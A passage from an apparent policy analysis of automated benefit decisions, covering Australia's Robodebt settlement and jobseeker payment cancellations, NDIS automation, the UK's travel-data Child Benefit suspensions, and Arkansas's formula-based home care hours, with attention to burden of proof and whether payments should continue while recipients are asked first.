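A first settlement in 2021 paid the victims about A$112 million. The inquiry then published thousands of documents that their lawyers had not seen, some of which supported a claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two victims sought to reopen the case, and in June 2026 the court approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on whether individual officials were liable. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should go out between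 October 2026 and March 2027, while people who ask for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

The new settlement also covers some people who never had a Robodebt themselves. If a debt contributed to someone's death, a person close to them who developed a psychiatric illness as a result can claim. A wrongful clawback can therefore do harm well beyond the amount demanded.

### Which faults a stricter standard would have caught

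Robodebt had at least four faults. Its arithmetic was wrong, it was unlawful, people had to disprove their debts, and officials seldom looked at a case before the department raised the debt. A stricter standard for withdrawing benefits would have dealt with some of these faults much better than others.

If Mia had applied for a benefit and the office had used her average income to turn her down, the arithmetic would have been just as wrong. The office could have avoided this error by using a method that worked, without a special standard for withdrawals. A demand for more evidence might have helped, depending on how officials understood it. Requiring them to be "90% sure" would have stopped nothing if they believed that averaging was accurate, but requiring a record of what the person earned in the fortnight in question would have stopped nearly all the false debts, because an average is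 not such a record.

Robodebt's lack of a legal basis has even less to do with asymmetry, because an agency needs legal authority to refuse a benefit as well as to take one back. Lawyers checked the proposal and gave correct advice, but the people preparing it for Cabinet left that advice out. Requiring more proof in each case would not have corrected that omission.

A stricter standard would have made the most difference by putting the burden of proof on the department. Under Robodebt, the department raised debts against people who did not answer its letters. With the burden reversed, Mia could have ignored her letter and owed nothing until the department obtained her pay records. Dan could have ignored his too, and might have kept A$5,525 that he was not entitled to. The department would have had to decide which cases were worth the effort of proving.

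The effort of examining records explains much of Robodebt's appeal. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, officials would have needed more than 21 years to examine 433,000 people's records. Robodebt was quick because it left recipients to find the evidence and raised debts against them if they could not.

Applicants also have to prove their income, but the same burden of proof is much heavier for a former recipient when an agency looks back over several years. An applicant needs payslips from this month. Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a person who got a letter in 2016 might have had to find payslips from five years earlier, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. The burden is also less reasonable for a former recipient, because the agency could have asked for proof at the time.

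Under Robodebt, the department formally met the standard of asking people before it raised a debt. This did little good because it treated a missing answer as proof that they owed money. Asking first protects people who open their post, understand the letter and still have their papers. For everyone else, the outcome depends on whether the rules favour the agency or the recipient when nobody answers.

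The right to appeal did not stop Robodebt. People who went to the tribunal could get their own debts cancelled, but the department did not apply those rulings to others with the same kind of debt. When every decision comes from one method, a successful appeal against one is evidence against all the others. An agency that took appeals seriously would have paused its use of the method after the first few losses, or appealed to get a definite ruling.

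The inquiry concluded that the early automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". An official who looked at Mia's file might have noticed that she had left her job in December. That would have helped her only if the official was free to act on it, and in the next Australian case the officials were not.

### Losing a payment for missed appointments

Australia introduced the Targeted Compliance Framework in 2018 to penalise jobseekers who repeatedly fail to do what their benefit requires, such as applying for a set number of jobs or attending appointments. For most jobseekers, an employment firm contracted by the government, known as a provider, sets these tasks and records any failures.

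A jobseeker who fails to do a required task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits, the provider checks whether the tasks are realistic for her, and after five, Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, does its own check. If it finds her capable of doing them, she enters the "Penalty Zone", where her first failure costs her one week's payment and her second costs two weeks'. A third failure cancels her payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

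The sums are large for the people concerned. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that the payment usually ranged from A$715.10 to A$836.50 a fortnight, while the poverty line for a single adult was A$978. A person who lost four weeks' money lost at least A$1,430 from an income already below that line.

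Until April 2022, the law stated that the government "must", as the last step, penalise anyone in the Penalty Zone who had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The official papers explaining the change said that a penalty might have no practical effect or might not be the right response, and gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

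Parliament had in effect adopted a stricter standard for one kind of withdrawal by adding a second question, whether losing the payment was an appropriate response in the person's circumstances. It did not require better evidence that she had missed the appointment.

The software continued to cancel payments as soon as an official recorded that a jobseeker had no reasonable excuse, as it had since 2018. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that these cancellations were unlawful from April 2022 until July 2024, when the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused them. They affected 964 people. (Some copies of the Ombudsman's report appear to show 9,642 because a footnote mark follows the number.) Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the pause, through a related power that the department did not suspend until September.

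### Why the officials in the process did not help

In each of these cases, a Services Australia official considered the person's excuse and decided whether to accept it. On paper, the system had the human decision-maker that Robodebt lacked.

But the official was answering only the old question, whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Suppose a man oversleeps and arrives late for an appointment. The official may be right to decide that he had no reasonable excuse and to record the failure. Under the 2022 law she should then ask whether four weeks without income is a sensible penalty for being five hours late. The system gave her no chance to ask this, because recording the failure triggered the cancellation. The Ombudsman found that officials did not consider whether the penalty was sensible themselves either.

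An agency can therefore involve an official in every case and still automate the decision that matters. Whether the official is a safeguard depends on which question she answers and whether the payment continues if she does nothing more. If payments had continued until an official separately chose to cancel them, people would have kept their money even though officials failed to consider the new question.

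The error began with misunderstandings in the department. DEWR's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how much of the process was automated. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant, and later said they had never designed the change to support automated decisions. The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, and neither agency changed its procedures or software. The software therefore still matched the written procedures, and the agencies' quality checks did not catch the error.

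Australian law allows DEWR to use computer programs for social security decisions, so the automation was not unlawful in itself. But the amendment created a discretion, and the courts have not settled whether an official must always exercise a discretion personally. In its guidance, the Ombudsman tells agencies not to automate discretions until they have independent legal advice.

Parliament had also tried to guard against this kind of failure. The same 2022 law required the head of DEWR to set out a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias in online employment services. More than three years later, the framework was still not in place. The department had drafted one but postponed it after the Robodebt inquiry to keep it consistent with wider rules the government was preparing on automated decisions.

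The known error may also be only part of the problem. The consulting firm Deloitte completed a review in June 2025 and could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. In 2020, DEWR's technical staff had already found another fault, which kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long.

### Suspending the payment before hearing the reason

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examines the decisions that lead up to a cancellation. Most jobseekers who miss a requirement have five business days to give a valid reason or make up for it before their payment stops. In the Penalty Zone, the system suspends the payment immediately and the person has to explain afterwards. The UK's tax authority followed a similar order when it suspended Child Benefit on the basis of travel data.

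There is an argument for treating the two groups differently. People in the Penalty Zone have collected five demerits, and Services Australia has judged them capable of doing what is required, so an agency might reasonably expect fewer of them to have a good excuse.

The figures don't support that. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone. Each report stopped someone's income. After talking to the person, Services Australia rejected 27% of the reports, or about 4,900. If it was right each time, 73% of the providers' reports were correct.

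People's explanations were mostly ordinary. In 21% of the rejected cases from July 2022 onwards, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In another 21%, the person had been confused and had, for instance, gone to the right place on the wrong day. In 7%, there had been no failure, because the person had done what was asked or the provider had not notified them properly. An official could have learned any of this by phoning the person before the payment stopped.

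The earlier steps were also unreliable, because some people built up demerits for not doing tasks they could not do. In three months of 2024, Services Australia carried out 3,820 of the checks that follow five demerits, and found that 51% of those jobseekers could not meet the requirements their provider had set. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed.

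This is strong evidence for asking recipients for their side before stopping their payments. Officials rejected more than a quarter of the reports once they heard it, and waiting five business days costs at most about a week of payments to people who turn out to have no excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that DEWR and Services Australia review the automatic suspensions and ideally give people in the Penalty Zone the same five days as everyone else.

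The report offers weaker evidence on whether cancelling a payment should require more proof than refusing one, because it has no comparable figures for applicants. It also suggests that a process that relies on people coming forward with an explanation will serve some of them badly. In the cases the Ombudsman's staff examined, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak for themselves and how willing they were to tell a stranger about their circumstances. Of the people whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, 46% were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of those using the service, and 24% had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with reading.

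### Who has to prove the loss afterwards

DEWR began contacting the affected jobseekers in June 2025, 11 months after it paused the cancellations and up to three years after they lost their money. It chose to compensate only those whose payment would have continued if an official had considered their circumstances properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each.

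The department's position has some logic, because if an official would have cancelled a payment anyway, the unlawful procedure did not change how much the person got. But the department had to guess what an official would have decided years earlier, often from thin records. If it found too little evidence of a loss, the jobseeker had to supply more information. People with further losses, such as the cost of a loan to pay the rent, had to make a separate claim. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this unfair, since the agency had made the error and then waited until the evidence was harder to find.

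Whether it is unfair to make a jobseeker prove her claim for compensation depends partly on how we view the compensation. If it is a new payment, she is an applicant, and applicants usually have to prove their case. If it reverses a withdrawal that should not have happened, the agency ought to show why she shouldn't get her money back. The second view seems right here, because otherwise an agency could escape the burden of proof by withdrawing payments unlawfully and waiting for people to claim.

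The Robodebt settlement comes closer to that view. People can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 on top of their refund if the government wrongly recovered money from them, without showing any evidence of loss. Most people who received a false debt but repaid nothing must show that it harmed them to get A$1,000. Anyone who wants more can have an individual assessment, which requires paperwork.

### The penalties return

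After the second report, the Australian government promised a reform specifically for decisions that take payments away. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published on 17 December, said that human decision-makers would consider a jobseeker's circumstances, including risks such as homelessness and domestic violence, before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment for failing to meet requirements. The department said that penalties would stay paused until it could clearly show that the process complied with the law.

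On 19 October 2026 the department announced that the cancellation powers would return a week later. It told the trade publication InnovationAus that it was making "necessary IT changes" and improving guidance and training (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). The penalties resumed on 26 October despite objections from welfare groups (The Point, 2026, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*).

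Those groups had sat on the department's advisory group and said the department had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated*, added that people often waited more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties. Such waits undermine the safeguard of asking jobseekers for an explanation before cancelling, because a jobseeker with five days to respond still has to get through to someone. The centre also reported more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause, far more than the figure of 964, which covers only unlawful cancellations under one section of the law.

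The two sides also disagree about how much of the process is still automatic. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre says the restored powers allow the system to cancel payments completely without human oversight. The department promised human decision-makers, but in the same announcement said it would remove automated decision-making "where required by law". The Centre's claim and the department's promise could both be true if the law gives officials discretion over some cancellations and not others. A jobseeker's protection would then depend on which section of the Act the department used, although she would lose the same money either way.

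### Proposals for all automated decisions

The other Australian proposals cover automated decisions in general. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that follows a recommendation of the Robodebt inquiry. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes one standard for the whole of government. Agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions, people would oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them, and anyone affected would have a right to a fast review.

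OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) tracks the bill through parliament. According to the page's machine-written summary, the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. If agencies had been following such a rule, it would have prevented the error in the jobseeker system, provided somebody noticed that "may" had created a discretion. It would not have been enough to prevent Robodebt, where the calculation involved no judgement and the main problem was that it was wrong.

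Chaney's description of the bill, like the EU AI Act, sorts decisions by risk and mentions no separate rule for withdrawing benefits. The bill is still before parliament, with no stage recorded after the day Chaney introduced it. Bills from outside the government rarely pass.

The government is working on its own framework for automated decision-making. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the work, which aims to make decisions "fair, accurate and transparent". The government has not yet announced the rules, so it is too early to know whether they will distinguish between granting a benefit and taking it away.

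A dispute over care for older people shows why that distinction could be awkward to write into a general law. In November 2025 Australia made it compulsory to use a tool that sets a person's level of home care funding from information collected by a human assessor. The assessors could not override it. The tool placed many people at a lower level of support after they asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse, and by mid-2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. If a law protected people only against withdrawals, an agency could argue that someone placed at a lower level was an applicant whose request for more help had failed. Chaney says that a later fix lets people correct the tool's results only if the results are "clearly incorrect".

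### Automating discretion in disability support

While these proposals were under discussion, Parliament passed a law that allows more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support such as personal care and equipment for disabled people. Participants' plans come up for reassessment, so the same agency regularly decides whether to give, continue or cut support. The law passed on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026).

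The NDIS bill let computer systems make what it called "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a judgement. The jobseeker system had failed because software took over a discretion that Parliament had meant for officials. The NDIS bill proposed to give software discretion openly, by statute. This avoids the problem of an agency acting without legal authority, but it doesn't make the judgements any better.

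In June, before the bill passed, Edward Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher objected to automating decisions about what support a disabled person needs. Writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026), they accepted that a computer can be faster and more reliable than a person at simple decisions with clear criteria. But decisions about support, they argued, have no single right answer and require someone to weigh up the details of that person's life. The bill required the government to issue guidance on automated decisions but did not specify what the guidance had to contain.

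Santow and Sacher also worried about what would happen after a mistake. A more senior officer can normally review an important NDIS decision. For automated decisions, the bill replaced this review with a power for the agency's chief executive to step in at their discretion. Santow and Sacher noted that governments use such override powers in immigration only in highly exceptional cases. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, a critical article written after the vote, says the final law gives decision-making powers to a computer program and removes the right of appeal. Santow and Sacher's claim is narrower and concerns only the ordinary internal review of automated decisions.

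None of these descriptions mentions extra protection for people who already receive support. Santow and Sacher's example, a decision about someone's support needs and funding, applies equally to a new applicant and to a participant whose plan is being reassessed. If the review rules work as Santow and Sacher described, participants will find it harder to change a decision to cut their support if a computer made it than if an official did. After Robodebt, there is good reason to make the computer's decisions easier to change than the official's, because one software fault can affect many people at once.

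## The UK Child Benefit suspensions based on travel data

In the autumn of 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 families because travel records suggested that the claimant had left the country. Most of the families were still entitled to the money. HMRC used data matching, not machine learning. It has since restarted the checks but now keeps paying while it waits for parents to respond, so the case allows a comparison between suspending payments before contacting parents and contacting them first.

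### Awards that go out of date

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit. In 2026–27 it pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. The parent must normally live in the UK. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC checks birth, residency and immigration records before it pays a new claim. After that, HMRC may not hear from the family until the child turns 16.

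The finding that a family qualifies for Child Benefit can be more than 15 years old. A check made when a baby was born in 2010 established where the parent lived then, but it is weak evidence of where she lives now. HMRC may therefore know more about a new applicant's residence than about a long-standing recipient's.

HMRC estimated that fraud and error cost it £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of its spending on Child Benefit. Most of this happened because claimants had not reported a change in their circumstances, and moving abroad was one of the most common changes. HMRC chose to look for signs that particular families had left the UK, and contacted fewer than 2% of claimants, rather than regularly asking every family to confirm its details. That seems reasonable, since a yearly form would also cut off some eligible families who forgot to return it.

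### What a passenger record leaves out

HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders. The Home Office compared them with the passenger lists that airlines must supply and returned the names of people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Payments may stop after eight weeks away, according to Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*.

Airlines send these lists before the flight, so a parent who cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing system did not hold its records of people entering. The match also covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

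Using travel data caused a particular problem in Northern Ireland, because many people there use Dublin airport and cross the land border by road. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy for a short break and came back through Dublin. HMRC stopped her benefit and asked for three months of bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records. The same article describes a father who flew both ways through Heathrow for a five-day holiday in Vienna. Two years later, HMRC told him it had no record of his return.

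The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reports that one woman was in intensive care with sepsis when her flight left. The Detail also interviewed Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire who HMRC believed had moved to Spain. She had no passport and had never been there.

HMRC knew about many of these gaps. The Home Office had advised it that the travel data could not establish where someone lived and should only be the start of an enquiry.

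### The pilot and its payroll check

Between March and December 2024, HMRC tried the match on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 names. HMRC dropped 79, for example because the claimant had died or was already under investigation. Experienced staff then looked for the others in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll system through which employers deduct tax. If a parent had kept a UK job during or after the supposed absence, HMRC closed the case. This check removed 527 people, or 12% of the original matches. Their payments continued, and HMRC did not contact them.

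HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656. It suspended each family's payments immediately and asked for proof that the parent lived in the UK. If nobody replied, it ended the claim.

In the final count, 61% of these enquiries found an ineligible claimant. HMRC had at first reported nearly three-quarters, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* says that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, which would account for most of the difference.

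Even with experienced staff and the payroll check, HMRC had suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families. It still considered the pilot a success and estimated that the full scheme would save about £14 for every £1 it cost.

### Why the check moved to the end

HMRC had planned to run the expanded scheme with staff from tax credits, an older benefit, who were used to compliance work. Those staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff instead. Checking payroll records takes some judgement, because a company director or someone drawing a workplace pension can appear in them while living abroad. At a workshop in May 2025, officials decided that new staff could not do this check at the start of a case, so they moved it to the end, when someone would decide whether to stop the benefit permanently.

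Under this change, every case would still go through the check before a final decision, but HMRC suspended payments first. In the pilot, a parent with a steady job would not have known about the match. In the rollout, she would have lost her payment and had to send in documents before anyone looked for her employer. Even if HMRC reached the same final decision in both cases, the rollout would have done her much more harm.

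John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told MPs that the officials had wrongly judged that the move would have no material effect, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The National Audit Office found that the officials had made the decision without a formal risk assessment, and that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

Two other changes added to the harm. For flights to most European countries, people now got a 14-page form with 73 questions instead of the pilot's 14-question form. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC discovered only after the rollout had begun. The longer search increased the risk of opening a case over an absence that had ended before the child was born.

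HMRC says its staff, not a computer, decided to suspend each payment. But without the payroll check, the staff had little evidence besides the travel record. As in the Australian jobseeker system, an official took part in every case but could not prevent the main mistake.

### How the errors spread before anyone noticed

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025 and then increased the pace from mid-September. Families had a month to reply, so answers to the first large batch were not due until mid-October. By then HMRC had suspended payments to more than 13,000 families. Around that time, it realised from the growing number of phone calls that something was wrong, but it still opened 5,240 more enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the most in any week, and stopped only at the end of the month.

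An agency that asks families before suspending their payments has to wait a month for replies. If it discovers a fault during that time, the affected families will have received an unnecessary letter but lost no income.

The pilot might have exposed the Northern Ireland problem. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from there, which might have been too few. In the rollout, HMRC opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland, and 744 of the families (90%) were eligible, according to a letter to the committee from Marks (2026). If the proportion in the pilot was anywhere near that, 140 cases would have been plenty to reveal the problem. But someone would have had to look at Northern Ireland separately, because a fault that affects 3% of cases hardly changes the overall success rate.

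At the end of October HMRC trained the new staff to do a simpler payroll check. By mid-November it had used this check to restore 5,327 payments automatically. Other parents could confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. HMRC apologised and paid eligible families the payments they had missed. The speed of the repair suggests that temporary staff could have done a basic version of the check from the start.

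### What share of the families were ineligible?

The pilot's 61% figure excludes people removed by the payroll check, because HMRC never opened enquiries into them. In the rollout, HMRC did open enquiries into such people, so the rollout results include them. To make the two stages comparable, the National Audit Office counted every match that HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed.

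| | Pilot | Rollout, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 | 5,327 |
| Found eligible in another way | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 |
| Ineligible, as a share of matches investigated | 54% | 38% |
| Ineligible, leaving out payroll removals | 61% | 49% |

The scheme's precision fell from 54% to 38% when measured the same way in both stages, or from 61% to 49% if payroll removals are excluded from both. Moving the payroll check can't explain the fall, because each comparison treats the people removed by that check the same way in both stages. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision to accept confirmation by phone, which may have let some ineligible people keep the benefit. The five-year search probably also contributed, by including people who had come home long before.

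The number of ineligible claimants is also uncertain because HMRC counts people who don't reply as ineligible. Marks told the committee in January that people who had not responded to letters or calls were "deemed to have left the country". HMRC's count of ineligible claimants rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, as it closed such cases. Failing to reply is some evidence that a claimant has emigrated, since someone who has moved to Australia is less likely to answer a letter sent to her old address. But Pearson also ignored her letter, because she thought it was a scam.

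In December 2025, newspapers reported that 14,994 families, or 63%, had been eligible, and that only 4.3% had been claiming wrongly. These figures came from *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, which gave the position on 30 November and listed 7,781 cases as still open. A third of the cases, mostly those of people who had not replied, therefore had no result yet, so the 4.3% was not an estimate of how many families were ineligible.

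HMRC later found that the figure of 14,994 was too high because HMRC had included cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected number of families confirmed as eligible by the end of November was 10,800. More families then proved their eligibility, and by 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 as eligible and 9,300, or 39%, as ineligible. The newspapers' figure for eligible families was therefore close to the final one, largely by accident, but the share claiming wrongly was about nine times what they had reported.

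### HMRC's reasons for suspending first

HMRC told the National Audit Office that the high share of ineligible claims in the pilot supported its decision to suspend payments immediately. The share was 61%, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries and 40% in its earlier tax credit enquiries.

That precision is a good reason to open an enquiry. A match raised the chance of ineligibility to 61%, from the roughly 1% that HMRC found in the pilot's random sample. But 39 of every 100 families that HMRC suspended were still eligible. Whether 61% is enough to stop payments before asking depends on how the harm to those 39 compares with the cost of paying the other 61 for another month, and HMRC did not make that comparison in its argument. HMRC had also achieved the 61% with the payroll check in place. When it moved the check, it kept the immediate suspensions without asking whether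 the pilot's result still justified them.

HMRC had a better argument in an internal report from November 2025, which The Detail obtained and reported in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC wrote that suspending payments had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". Pearson's case supports this. She ignored the letter but noticed the missing payment, rang HMRC and had her benefit back a week later. However, this is a reason to suspend payments only to people who have had a chance to answer a letter and haven't.

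Before the rollout, HMRC had described the effect on eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden". It later pointed out that complaints had stayed low and it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. This is weak evidence that the harm was small, because families had to ask for compensation and show that they had lost money or suffered distress. HMRC could not say how long the average eligible family went without its payment. Its monthly figures imply that about 1,600 eligible families were still waiting for HMRC to confirm their eligibility at the end of December, at least two months after it suspended their payments.

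Suspending first in effect treated recipients like new applicants, who get nothing until HMRC is satisfied that they live in the UK.

### What it would have cost to ask first

Suppose HMRC had given everyone in the rollout four weeks to reply before suspending payments. As an illustration, take 9,000 ineligible claims, each for one child at the 2026–27 rate:

9,000 × 4 × £27.05 = £973,800

Asking first would therefore have cost roughly £1 million in payments to people who weren't entitled to them. That is less than 2% of the £60 million HMRC gives as the rollout's gross savings. Families on Child Benefit have 1.7 children on average, which would raise the cost to about £1.4 million, and waiting eight weeks would double it. HMRC could try to recover the money, though this may be difficult when someone has moved abroad.

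Stopping payments a month later costs HMRC little, because most of the savings come from ending claims that would otherwise have continued for years. The savings average about £6,300 per ineligible claim, or more than four years of payments for one child. HMRC saves nearly all of that whether it stops the payments in September or October. A delay would matter more for a large one-off grant, where a single payment could be the entire loss.

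Suspending first also takes money from eligible families. If each of the 14,400 eligible families lost four weeks' payments for one child, HMRC withheld about £1.6 million from them, more than it kept from ineligible claimants over the same period. The families got the money back later, but they had to prove where they lived while they were short of money. The comparison favours asking first unless a pound that HMRC might never recover matters much more than a pound that a family has to do without for a month.

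### The relaunch of March 2026

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 and restored the payroll check as the first step. It now writes to parents and keeps paying for at least a month while it waits for a reply. If they don't reply, it suspends the payments and gives them another month before deciding. A missing payment can therefore still alert someone like Pearson, but only after they haven't answered a letter.

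The match now includes ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and parents can send it online. The new form is six pages long and allows for people who never made the trip, as an adviser had suggested when HMRC consulted advice groups. Another adviser worried that a month was too short, because HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive.

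The payroll check does not cover parents who are self-employed or living on benefits, and The Detail reports that they make up most of the cases. If the travel records are wrong, these parents still have to prove where they live, but they now have some time to do it before they lose any money.

HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, and by 27 July it had opened almost 4,100. It had closed about 650 of them and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the rollout, but that figure includes people whom the payroll check now removes beforehand. Without them, it would be about 50%, so the results so far show no improvement in precision among the families HMRC contacts after that check. It is also too early to judge because more than 80% of the new cases were still open, and in the rollout HMRC confirmed most eligible families first and closed the unanswered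 cases later.

Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that HMRC forecast in 2024. He attributes the shortfall to the rollout stopping early and the relaunch starting slowly, not to the extra month of payments. To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC is considering searching a longer period of travel records again. It says that this time it will exclude absences that ended before the award began and take steps to avoid investigating the same person twice over the same trip.

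## Systems that both cut and gave: Arkansas home care and Telangana food cards

HMRC's travel check could only take money away from families already receiving it, so there were no refused applicants to compare them with. By contrast, a formula in Arkansas cut some disabled people's home care and increased other people's. Officials in the Indian state of Telangana cancelled food cards and rejected applications for them using software that links government records.

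### How Arkansas began setting care hours by formula

ARChoices is a Medicaid programme in Arkansas that pays carers to help about 8,800 older and disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so they can stay out of nursing homes. For years, state nurses visited each person and used their judgement to decide how many hours of care the state would pay for. In January 2016, the state kept the visits but stopped letting nurses set the hours.

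Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who challenged the new method, describes how it worked. The nurse asked more than 280 questions, such as whether the person could turn over in bed or get to the toilet. Software used the answers, along with diagnoses and treatments, to place the person in one of 23 "Resource Utilization Groups", each with a set number of hours of care. The software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

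The main argument for a formula is that two people who give the same answers get the same hours, no matter which nurse visits. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal government approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool. But the formula could not add hours for a need that the questions missed, as a nurse could. The formula was also hard to check. The department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind the hours for each group, and senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm. At a federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the grouping system reached different results for the same person.

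Bradley Ledgerwood, a former alderman in Cash, Arkansas, has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. His parents care for him, and the state used to pay for 56 hours of that care a week. The formula cut this by 43%, to 32 hours, although his condition had not changed, as Brown, Richardson and colleagues report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*. The money no longer covered his mother's work, and the family began to consider a nursing home.

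### Who lost hours and who gained them

Davis reported in *Judge* (2018) that 47% of the recipients assessed by May 2016 lost hours, 43% gained hours and 10% kept the same hours. The figures come from a review by the department, which told a court that it did not regularly keep such statistics. Legal Aid said about 4,000 people had their hours cut, which is 47% of the whole programme. But the state normally reassessed people once a year, so probably fewer than that had lost hours after five months.

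The formula cut hours for 47% of recipients and raised them for 43%. Whether this roughly redistributed hours depends on the size of the changes, which the department never published. Legal Aid of Arkansas gives a hypothetical example in which the average cut is six hours a week and the average increase is two. For every 100 recipients, 47 would then lose a total of 282 hours a week and 43 would gain 86, so the state would pay for 196 fewer hours a week.

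People with the greatest needs appear to have lost the most hours, judging by the weekly limits. The two programmes that ARChoices replaced had allowed up to about 48 and 56 hours a week. By November 2016, Davis reports, one person had qualified for the new maximum of 81 hours, 158 people got 46, and everyone else assessed got 37 or fewer. Someone who used to get 50 hours was almost certain to lose some. Most of the 100 or so people who went to Legal Aid had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost between 20% and 60% of them, though people with small cuts had less reason to look for a lawyer.

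The recipients who sued described going without food, sitting in soiled clothing and facing a greater risk of falls, according to Midpage. Nobody collected similar accounts from the 43% who gained hours. If nurses had been giving some of them too few hours, those people may have lived with the same problems for years before the formula raised their hours. Scrapping the formula would have restored Ledgerwood's hours but taken away the hours that the 43% had gained.

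### Why the state lost in court

Ledgerwood first sued in federal court with another recipient, Ethel Jacobs. The judge dismissed his claim because he lacked standing at that point, and ordered the state not to reduce Jacobs's care until the case was over, according to Justia's docket for *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*. In November 2016 she won on her argument that the state had not given her adequate notice of the cut, but lost on her other argument, that the state had no ascertainable standards for deciding how much care to give (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, 2016).

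In January 2017 seven recipients, Ledgerwood among them, sued in a state court. The court temporarily stopped the department from reassessing them or cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November (summarised in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it adopted a proper rule. When the department invited public comment on its plans for ARChoices, it had not said specifically what the new method was or why it was significant.

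The state therefore lost because its public notice was faulty, whether or not the formula gave people the right hours. Requiring proper notice suits a change that affects thousands of people at once. When Congress cuts a benefit, as in *Atkins v. Parker*, the legislative process takes the place of individual hearings. An agency that writes its own formula skips that process, and the nearest substitute is public notice with a chance to comment. This remedy is limited, because an agency can publish the same formula again with proper notice. The department did so after five public hearings, and Griffen lifted his ban in October 2018.

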